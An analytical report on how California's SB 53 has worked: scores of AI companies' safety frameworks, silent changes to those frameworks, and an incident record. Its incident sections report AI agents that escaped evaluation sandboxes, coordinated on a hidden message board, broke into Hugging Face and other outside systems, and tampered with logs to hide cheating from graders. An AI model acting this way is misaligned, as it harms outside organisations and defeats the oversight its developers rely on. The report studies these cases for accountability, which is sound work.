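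Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. These scores overstate the frameworks' weakness, because the benchmark is deliberately aspirational and AI risk management is a young field. But a company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54 percent, so competitors have already promised much of what a typical framework lacks.

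The most common gaps were serious. No company committed to a real process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1 percent of jailbreak attempts may succeed. To address the risk of a model escaping human control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk.

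These gaps limit what SB 53 can achieve, because a company that says it "may" pause development has made no promise the attorney general could enforce. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks worked better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, so a company can score well with a threshold set so high that nothing would reach it. Scoring also involves judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Still, the study assessed versions written before SB 53 took effect, so it is a useful baseline.

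### Changes missing from the changelog

Companies keep revising their frameworks, so a score applies to only one version. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much of each revision a reader could learn from the company's own account of it, such as a changelog, an announcement, or a redline (a copy with every edit marked). Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks, including nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label.

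Seven of the companies had issued more than one version. From these Zhu took twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, recording whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added each one. A change counted as material if it altered at least one of six things:

- the commitment's scope;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who must act;
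- how strongly the wording binds the company;
- what the company will disclose;
- what follows from a given result.

Zhu then asked what someone who read only the company's account would learn about each material change. If the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction, the change was announced. If the account named the commitment or its general area but not what had happened to it, the change was partially announced. Otherwise it was silent. Let *M* be the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number silent. The silent revision rate has two forms:

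strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Microsoft's February 2026 revision, for example, contained 21 material changes, of which Microsoft announced 3, partially announced 5 and left out 13. The strict rate, which counts partial announcements as omissions, is therefore 18 / 21, or 86 percent, and the lenient rate is 13 / 21, or 62 percent. In one of the partially announced changes, Microsoft replaced a promise to discuss improving the framework every six months with a promise to do so at least every twelve. It wrote in the changelog only that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers could tell that the schedule had changed but not that Microsoft had relaxed it.

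In the eight pairs for which a company published an account of its revisions, 64 percent of the 392 material changes were silent by the strict standard and 30 percent by the lenient one. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account. Longer accounts did not clearly lower the share of silent changes. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to more than 14,000 words, but 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were silent by the strict standard. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause development unilaterally, but did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

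Zhu also found that 75 percent of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments as changes lowers the share to about 48 percent. Zhu also classed a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, and excluding those mixed cases lowers the 75 percent to 70. Companies were loosening many old commitments while making new ones, so the overall picture is less alarming than the 75 percent figure alone.

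Some of the loosening was the kind that critics of SB 53 predicted. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 rate. On September 22, 2025, a week before Newsom signed the law, it replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates" and told readers that it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI had a rule that it would deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. In June 2026, after the law took effect, it replaced that limit with general criteria for acceptable risk. Companies were evidently willing to drop numbers with or without a state penalty, so later cases such as xAI's are weak evidence that the law caused the change.

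Companies weakened commitments silently more often than they strengthened them silently. By the strict standard, which requires a changelog to make clear what changed, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, which requires only a mention of the general area, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have added.

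The reliability of these numbers depends on the coding, most of which language models did. Anthropic's Claude coded the changes first, Zhu adjudicated many of the results, and further runs of Claude and two other Claude models checked them. No second person coded the changes independently, and Anthropic is one of the companies studied. The two other models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction. They agreed much less on whether a company had announced a change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

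The strict rate changed less under these checks than the lenient one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell from 67 to 64 percent, while the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30. If a whole section counts as announced whenever the company announced any change within it, the strict rate is 49 percent. Readers who rely on changelogs probably miss a large share of the changes, but the exact share is too uncertain to rely on. There is also no comparable figure for other corporate policies, so we can't tell whether 64 percent is unusually high.

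### A justification but no list

SB 53 requires a company that revises its safety framework to give a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that this is the wrong thing to ask for, because a company can honestly and persuasively explain why it revised its framework without listing the commitments it changed.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. But a company can satisfy this requirement with a general remark about each area. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction, but would also accept a redline. One April 2026 revision of Anthropic's framework had five material changes. The redline marked all of them, while the changelog and version history identified only three. However, a redline marks a corrected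 comma and a lowered safeguard in the same way.

Researchers and journalists can largely make up for the missing list by comparing the two versions by computer, which takes seconds. But this works only if the old version is still available.

Readers could not check the changes Anthropic reported making to its Frontier Compliance Framework, because only the July 2026 version was on the company's portal when Zhu collected the documents. Anthropic published the framework on December 19, 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and kept it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had maintained since 2023. In language close to the statute's, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. It revised the framework in March, June and July 2026 and listed the changes each time. In June, for instance, it revised its threshold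 for help with new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which could mean a higher or lower threshold.

Having two documents also makes it harder to tell what Anthropic has bound itself to do. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of the scaling policy because they considered it more comprehensive than the compliance framework. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a detailed passage on security audits from the scaling policy, including an expectation of testing by renowned outside experts. The compliance framework has a shorter counterpart, which states that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Zhu counts this as a relocation, so it is included in the 75 percent. But if the compliance framework is the document that SB 53 makes binding, the shorter promise may be easier to enforce than the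 longer one was. OpenAI likewise has two documents, having added a Frontier Governance Framework to its older Preparedness Framework in May 2026.

### Company ratings before and after January 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, rated the companies themselves just before SB 53 took effect and again several months later. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) appeared in December 2025, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to June 3, appeared in July 2026. A panel of outside experts grades companies in six areas. The institute converts the grades to numbers, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0, and averages them.

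| Company | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Safety frameworks grade, December 2025 | Safety frameworks grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D- |
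| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |

The three leading companies' overall scores barely changed. Among the five American companies, the frameworks grade rose for Anthropic and Meta, fell for Google DeepMind and xAI, and stayed the same for OpenAI. If the law had improved frameworks at every company, the grades should have changed more uniformly. Small differences between the editions also mean little. Alibaba Cloud's frameworks grade rose although it has published no framework, because reviewers gave it some credit for its safety team. The institute also added a panelist and two indicators. It gave the reviewers a summary of SB 53's provisions, which may have changed what they expected of companies.

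The reviewers' comments are more informative than the grades. The reviewers noted that the five American companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. They also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from this that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. SB 53 was in force during part of that retreat but did not prevent it, because the law lets companies weaken their frameworks.

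A second index provides only a baseline so far, as there appears to be no 2026 edition yet. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave the major developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. They suggested that large companies try to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritize openness. If so, a legal duty to disclose could matter most for companies that had chosen secrecy, such as xAI, which scored 14.

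### Did the law change the documents?

The best evidence that SB 53 had some effect is the timing of two frameworks. Anthropic published its compliance framework in the last two weeks of December 2025. On December 30, xAI replaced its "Risk Management Framework" with a document whose title begins "Frontier Artificial Intelligence", which is close to the statute's term. Both are hard to explain as coincidence. But there is no visible sign that the law led any new company to publish a framework. Zhu's collection from September 2026 covers the same twelve companies that METR had listed the previous December.

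It is harder to tell whether the law changed the contents. Zhu split the revisions at January 1, 2026, when the law took effect. By the strict standard, 60 percent of material changes were silent in the three earlier revisions with an account, and 67 percent in the five later ones. These rates show no improvement, but they come from different sets of companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both periods. Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent. The comparison also excludes revisions published with a redline. Anthropic published four of those after the law took effect and only one before, so including them would make the later period look better.

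The direction of the changes is slightly more encouraging. Across all twelve pairs, the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 78 percent before 2026 to 72 percent afterwards. If new commitments are also counted, Zhu's figures imply that weakenings fell further, from about 58 percent of all material changes to 41 percent, because companies added 121 commitments in the six later revisions, compared with 52 in the six earlier ones. The increase in additions is consistent with companies filling in topics that the law required them to cover. However, nearly half of the later additions came from Meta, and without Meta weakenings made up about 52 percent of the later changes.

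Even if frameworks clearly improved, SB 53 would not necessarily be the cause. The EU Code also requires signatories to maintain a safety framework, reassess it at least every twelve months, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A company that sells in both markets can revise its framework once to satisfy both sets of rules. xAI's June 2026 framework and Anthropic's compliance changelog both use the term "systemic risk", which comes from European law, whereas SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk". Companies also revise their frameworks in response to competition and new findings about what models can do, and nothing in the published record separates these causes.

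Microsoft came closest to saying that regulation caused a change in its framework. It moved from reviewing the framework twice a year to once, and its changelog attributed the new schedule to "regulatory obligations" without naming any. Both SB 53 and the EU Code require a review at least once a year, but Microsoft could have kept its stricter schedule under either. In this case the legal minimum seems to have become the company's target, though how often a company reviews its framework probably has little effect on catastrophic risk.

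Companies may also not be fully meeting the duty to explain revisions. Zhu counted 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 framework and found no changelog, announcement or other explanation from the company. Zhu does not allege a violation. SB 53 does not define a material modification of a framework, but if 44 changes to individual commitments do not count as one, the duty covers very little.

### From better documents to safer conduct

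A better framework lowers risk only if the company follows it. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. SB 53 now penalizes that kind of lapse, and critics have accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. Conversely, a company with cautious lawyers might publish a thin framework but test its models thoroughly, and every study described here would underrate it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice and must assume that companies' official reports are true.

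A company can also follow a detailed framework faithfully and still miss the danger, because some of the tests that frameworks rely on cannot show what regulators want to know. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that good behavior in a test cannot rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals a goal during testing gives the same answers as a model without that goal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

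This argument applies more to deception than to dangerous capabilities. Seth and Sankarapu accept that ordinary tests can show that a model has a given capability, so a commitment to test whether a model can help with biological weapons can still be valuable. To detect deception, they propose that outside evaluators examine a model's internal workings. In one experiment they cite, researchers using this method caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. The method needs access to the model's weights or internal activity, and SB 53 does not require developers to give anyone that access.

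## What the incident record shows

A safety framework describes what a company intends to do. California relies on incident reports to learn when something has gone wrong. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in the AI Safety Newsletter article *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* that governments need these alerts so that they can intervene before incidents "escalate into catastrophic outcomes".

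The first serious test of SB 53's reporting requirement came in July 2026. During an internal OpenAI evaluation, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials later concluded that the law did not require the incident to be reported.

### Who knew what, and when

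OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack. In May and June the company was training research models whose agents were mostly supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The rest of the timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a test of hacking skills but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board.

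The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish, and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19 another alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were involved.

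California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, describes the order of events differently. He writes in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference could matter legally, because SB 53's reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident.

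The July 21 announcement left many questions open. Two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company was still investigating and avoided their questions (Fortune, 2026). In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's updates revealed that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other online services.

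On August 10 the state Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26.

Outside investigators published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) the same day, based on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of those had joined the attack.

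OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or whether it had acted properly on what it knew. Greenblatt (2026) says OpenAI defined the period in scope as July 7 to 13, while Mission Local reports an 18-day period starting on June 26. Neither period includes late May, so the outsiders with the best access never examined when OpenAI could have raised the alarm, and the public has only the company's own account of those weeks.

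### Four kinds of incident, one breach

In July, before most of these details were public, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI compared the breach with the four kinds of event that SB 53 makes reportable. They concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that three did not apply and that the other was arguable.

**Theft of or tampering with model weights.** Nobody has reported that the agents copied or altered a frontier model's weights. Even if the agents had done so, the breach would not qualify, because the statute also requires a death or bodily injury and the breach caused neither.

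**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct fits the statute's description quite well, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm must also reach the scale the law sets for a catastrophe. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories, which is a serious intrusion but far below that scale.

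**Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of the agents for several days, but the statute again requires a death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also counted property damage, so lawyers could have argued over whether the stolen credentials and rebuilt servers qualified.

**Deception of the developer** is the only kind of incident that a developer must report even if nobody has been harmed, but it must meet three conditions of its own.

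The incident counts only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything, so the agents might only have been using every available means to solve their task. The August reports strengthened the case for deception. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, and wrote explicitly in their reasoning that they were doing this so the evaluator would not notice they had cheated. OpenAI also found that none of the observed attempts changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately saw, but a prosecutor could argue that a model can use deceptive techniques without succeeding. The agents were mostly trying to fool automated graders rather than human reviewers, according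 to OpenAI, and the company could argue that a program for scoring a test is not one of its controls.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to find out whether agents would deceive the company or attack a real business. Some of the earlier misconduct, in May, took place during training runs rather than evaluations.

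Finally, the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, since an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries is far less severe than mass casualties. OpenAI has since made that position harder to defend by calling the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is reassuring about OpenAI's products but less so about its internal use of models, which the statutory definition of catastrophic risk also covers. The statute does not set a baseline for measuring the increase in risk.

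All three conditions must hold. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has grown, until someone investigates, and reports are supposed to prompt those investigations.

Snow gave Cal OES's view 16 days before the evidence of log tampering became public, and Cal OES has not published its reasoning. Four months later, in early December, the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any of the year's incidents had met the threshold, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The breach probably fell outside the law, but a developer that assumed the same in a similar case would be taking some risk.

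Even if a report had been mandatory, it might have given the state little information. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after it disclosed the incident publicly. The form requires little beyond a short description. Arnold and Llerena list the questions that matter for judging the danger, such as how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behavior before. OpenAI answered several of these in August, though SB 53 did not require it to.

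### The other incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face breach was one of several incidents. OpenAI disclosed on July 20 that it had paused a pre-release model after it escaped its isolated test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's Hugging Face announcement. None of these incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

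| Event | Did SB 53 require a report? | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| April: an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, asked to break out of an isolated system, went further than asked and found a way to the wider internet | Apparently not; no known injury, and the test invited an escape | Anthropic disclosed it |
| May: OpenAI agents hijacked a German website | No, according to Mission Local | Reuters, in early September |
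| July: OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES; arguable as deception | Hugging Face on July 16; OpenAI named its models on July 21 |
| July: OpenAI agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | No published official view; no known injury | OpenAI, on August 26 |
| Disclosed in July: an OpenAI pre-release model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub | Apparently not; no known injury | OpenAI, on July 20 |
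| Disclosed in summer: Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems | No, according to Mission Local | Anthropic, days after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Disclosed in summer: Meta models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems | No, according to Mission Local | Meta, days after OpenAI's disclosure |

From this list one can work out a capture rate, meaning the share of known serious incidents that the law obliges a developer to report:

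capture rate = reportable incidents / known serious incidents

The rate is zero out of seven on Cal OES's reading of the law, or one out of seven (about 14 percent) if the Hugging Face breach counts as deception. If an incident is serious only when agents entered an outsider's systems, there are four events, and the rate is either zero or 25 percent, again depending on whether the breach counts as deception.

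The denominator of the capture rate is very uncertain. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Using that figure, the capture rate would be about 1 percent at most. But the figure covers only OpenAI, and some of those cases may have been trivial. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, so outsiders can't tell which ones were serious. The Decoder reported that METR has separately documented 44 cases at major developers, but these include agents that only faked their results. The two counts may also overlap.

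Even the count of seven events is uncertain. OpenAI treats the takeover of its own research cluster and the Hugging Face breach as parts of the same episode, while the attorney general lists the takeover among other, similar attacks. The rows for Anthropic and Meta may each cover more than one incident.

The list is also a biased sample, because it contains only events that became public. If a developer had confidentially reported a deceptive model to Cal OES, that incident would be missing from the list, and the true capture rate would be higher. Incidents that companies neither had to report nor chose to disclose would lower it. When KQED surveyed the field in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and KQED noted that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI and others did not mean they had had none. Meta disclosed its own soon afterwards.

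If "serious" means a death or a billion dollars in damage, none of the seven events qualifies, and there is no rate to calculate. Under that definition, nothing the law was written for has happened yet, so it has not failed to capture anything.

### A missed warning or a deliberate limit?

That is roughly how defenders of the law see it. Legislators knew they were leaving some incidents out. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the 2025 amendments limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Cal OES told Mission Local that the law is not meant to capture every security breach involving an AI company. If a small state office received a notice about every misbehaving agent, it might overlook an important one.

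Defenders can also point out that the public learned of the incident anyway. OpenAI announced its role one day after connecting its agents to the attack, though the law would have allowed 15 days. It then published a technical report of more than 30 pages and let outside investigators in, neither of which SB 53 requires. KQED reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

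The Hugging Face case is weak evidence for voluntary disclosure, however, because the victim had already gone public. OpenAI's technical report shows that Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an internal OpenAI server, so Hugging Face might well have identified OpenAI even if the company had stayed silent. The German website case is less favorable, since the public learned of it from journalists about four months later. The GitHub escape is better evidence that companies will volunteer bad news, because there is no sign that an outsider was about to expose it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their latest breakouts only after OpenAI's announcement, perhaps because it prompted them to look or because they expected questions.

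Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what to leave out, as OpenAI did when it limited the outside investigation. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. If so, firms may disclose less after seeing what happened to OpenAI.

The case that the law missed a warning rests mainly on what OpenAI's staff saw in late May. If California had required developers to report any unauthorized internet access by a frontier model within 15 days, a report on the access staff observed around May 26 would have been due by about June 10, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A report based on the June 27 alert would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the attack.

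An earlier report might not have prevented the attack. The team that noticed the forbidden internet access did not get that information to OpenAI's own incident leaders, so it might not have reached the state either. A legal deadline could have given the company a reason to build a better internal channel. But Cal OES could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing, and a short description of an agent leaving notes for other agents might not have alarmed anyone in June. The most likely benefit is that someone at OpenAI would have had to decide in writing, before the attack, whether the behavior was dangerous.

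Both readings are partly right. Legislators limited the duty on purpose, but in doing so removed much of what its supporters had promised. A California State Senate press release about an earlier version of SB 53 gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what developers would have to report. Both happened in July 2026, apparently without creating any duty to report. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials learn little new from a system that mostly captures mass death and enormous damage.

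Arnold and Llerena propose that developers instead report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures. To limit the burden, they suggest letting developers file many of these reports periodically, and combine and anonymize some. The two companies most involved in the July breach also want broader duties. Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents, and OpenAI asked California later that month to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation.

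The confidential summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to Cal OES could also have included a warning, since the models behind the breach were in internal use. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI mentioned its agents' behavior in such a summary. If it did, the information may have stayed within Cal OES. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, limits access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. It lets Cal OES forward incident and whistleblower reports to other officials, but that provision does not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions puzzling, because the federal government would probably have to lead the response to a national security threat.

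### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Mission Local in September that he believed the vetoed bill would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He was running for Congress at the time. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong.

His claim is plausible as far as reporting goes. SB 1047 would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident", which it defined as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways. These included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face breach fits both descriptions. Developers would have had to report such events even if nobody was injured and no model deceived anyone, so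 most of the reasons the breach fell outside SB 53 would not have applied under SB 1047.

It would not have removed all of them. SB 1047 required the incident to increase the risk of a "critical harm", which meant a disaster on a scale broadly similar to SB 53's catastrophes. OpenAI could therefore have argued, as it could under SB 53, that an intrusion with limited damage did not show an increased risk of such a disaster. The argument would have been weaker under SB 1047, which required only a demonstrable increase in risk, whereas SB 53 requires a material one.

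It is less clear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that under the bill the state could have started to set up mandatory audits and required companies to take additional measures against loss of control. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill would have required developers to get a yearly independent audit from January 1, 2026. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was poorly isolated, but the audit might not have begun by July.

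The bill's other main safeguards look less relevant. Its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models would not have applied to the model that drove most of the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Its shutdown requirement would have added little, because OpenAI could already stop the test. On June 27, OpenAI's staff judged that they didn't need to.

### What Cal OES has received

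Cal OES has published almost nothing about the reports it receives. Its page on the law gives no count, and outsiders cannot obtain the reports through a public records request. Snow's testimony showed that Cal OES did not think OpenAI had to report the breach, but not how many reports, if any, other developers had filed.

Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She was the lawmaker overseeing the subject, so outsiders are unlikely to know more. A developer can comply with the incident rule by filing nothing if no event has met the threshold, so her remark is not evidence that companies are breaking the law.

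The first official information should come in Cal OES's anonymized annual summary, which is due from January 2027 and will cover only incidents the office has reviewed. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the office holds to the view Snow gave in August, the summary will omit the Hugging Face breach and may well omit every other event in the table.

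The summary could therefore report zero incidents for a year in which AI agents broke into several organizations. Readers could not tell whether companies had nothing to report, had failed to report, or had correctly judged that their incidents fell below the threshold. If the total were one or two, Cal OES would have a reason to be vague, because so few companies are large frontier developers that any useful detail might identify the one involved.

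According to Ziosi and colleagues, early choices such as how to sort incident information will shape how California manages AI risk for years. One such choice is whether Cal OES publishes more than the statute requires, for example how many reports it received, how many came from the public, and how many it judged to fall below the threshold. The statute does not appear to forbid publishing those figures.

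## What complaints, lawsuits and amendments show about enforcement

Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for penalties under SB 53. If he never does, the law's duties may still influence companies that fear bad publicity or have cautious lawyers, but a company willing to take the risk would have little reason to comply. By early December 2026, no penalty under the law had become public.

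### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a violation came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

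OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model.

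The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI says it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode also objected, writing that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has apparently taken no public action over the model in the ten months since. Anyone can read the framework and judge whether OpenAI's interpretation is plausible, so a lack of information can't fully explain the inaction. The office may have found the interpretation reasonable, decided the case was too small, or opened a confidential inquiry.

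OpenAI resolved the ambiguity by explaining what its rule meant in the same report that announced the model had passed. If a court accepted that, companies could wait for test results before deciding how strict their frameworks were. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements. It would not obviously excuse a company that violated its framework while believing it had complied, though no court has ruled on the question.

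Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it. The complaint was possible only because OpenAI had written down a fairly specific trigger.

### A lawsuit under older laws

Bonta moved faster after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

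In a complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He writes that OpenAI had assured the public of robust monitoring and secure test environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. He also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has tested these claims.

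OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

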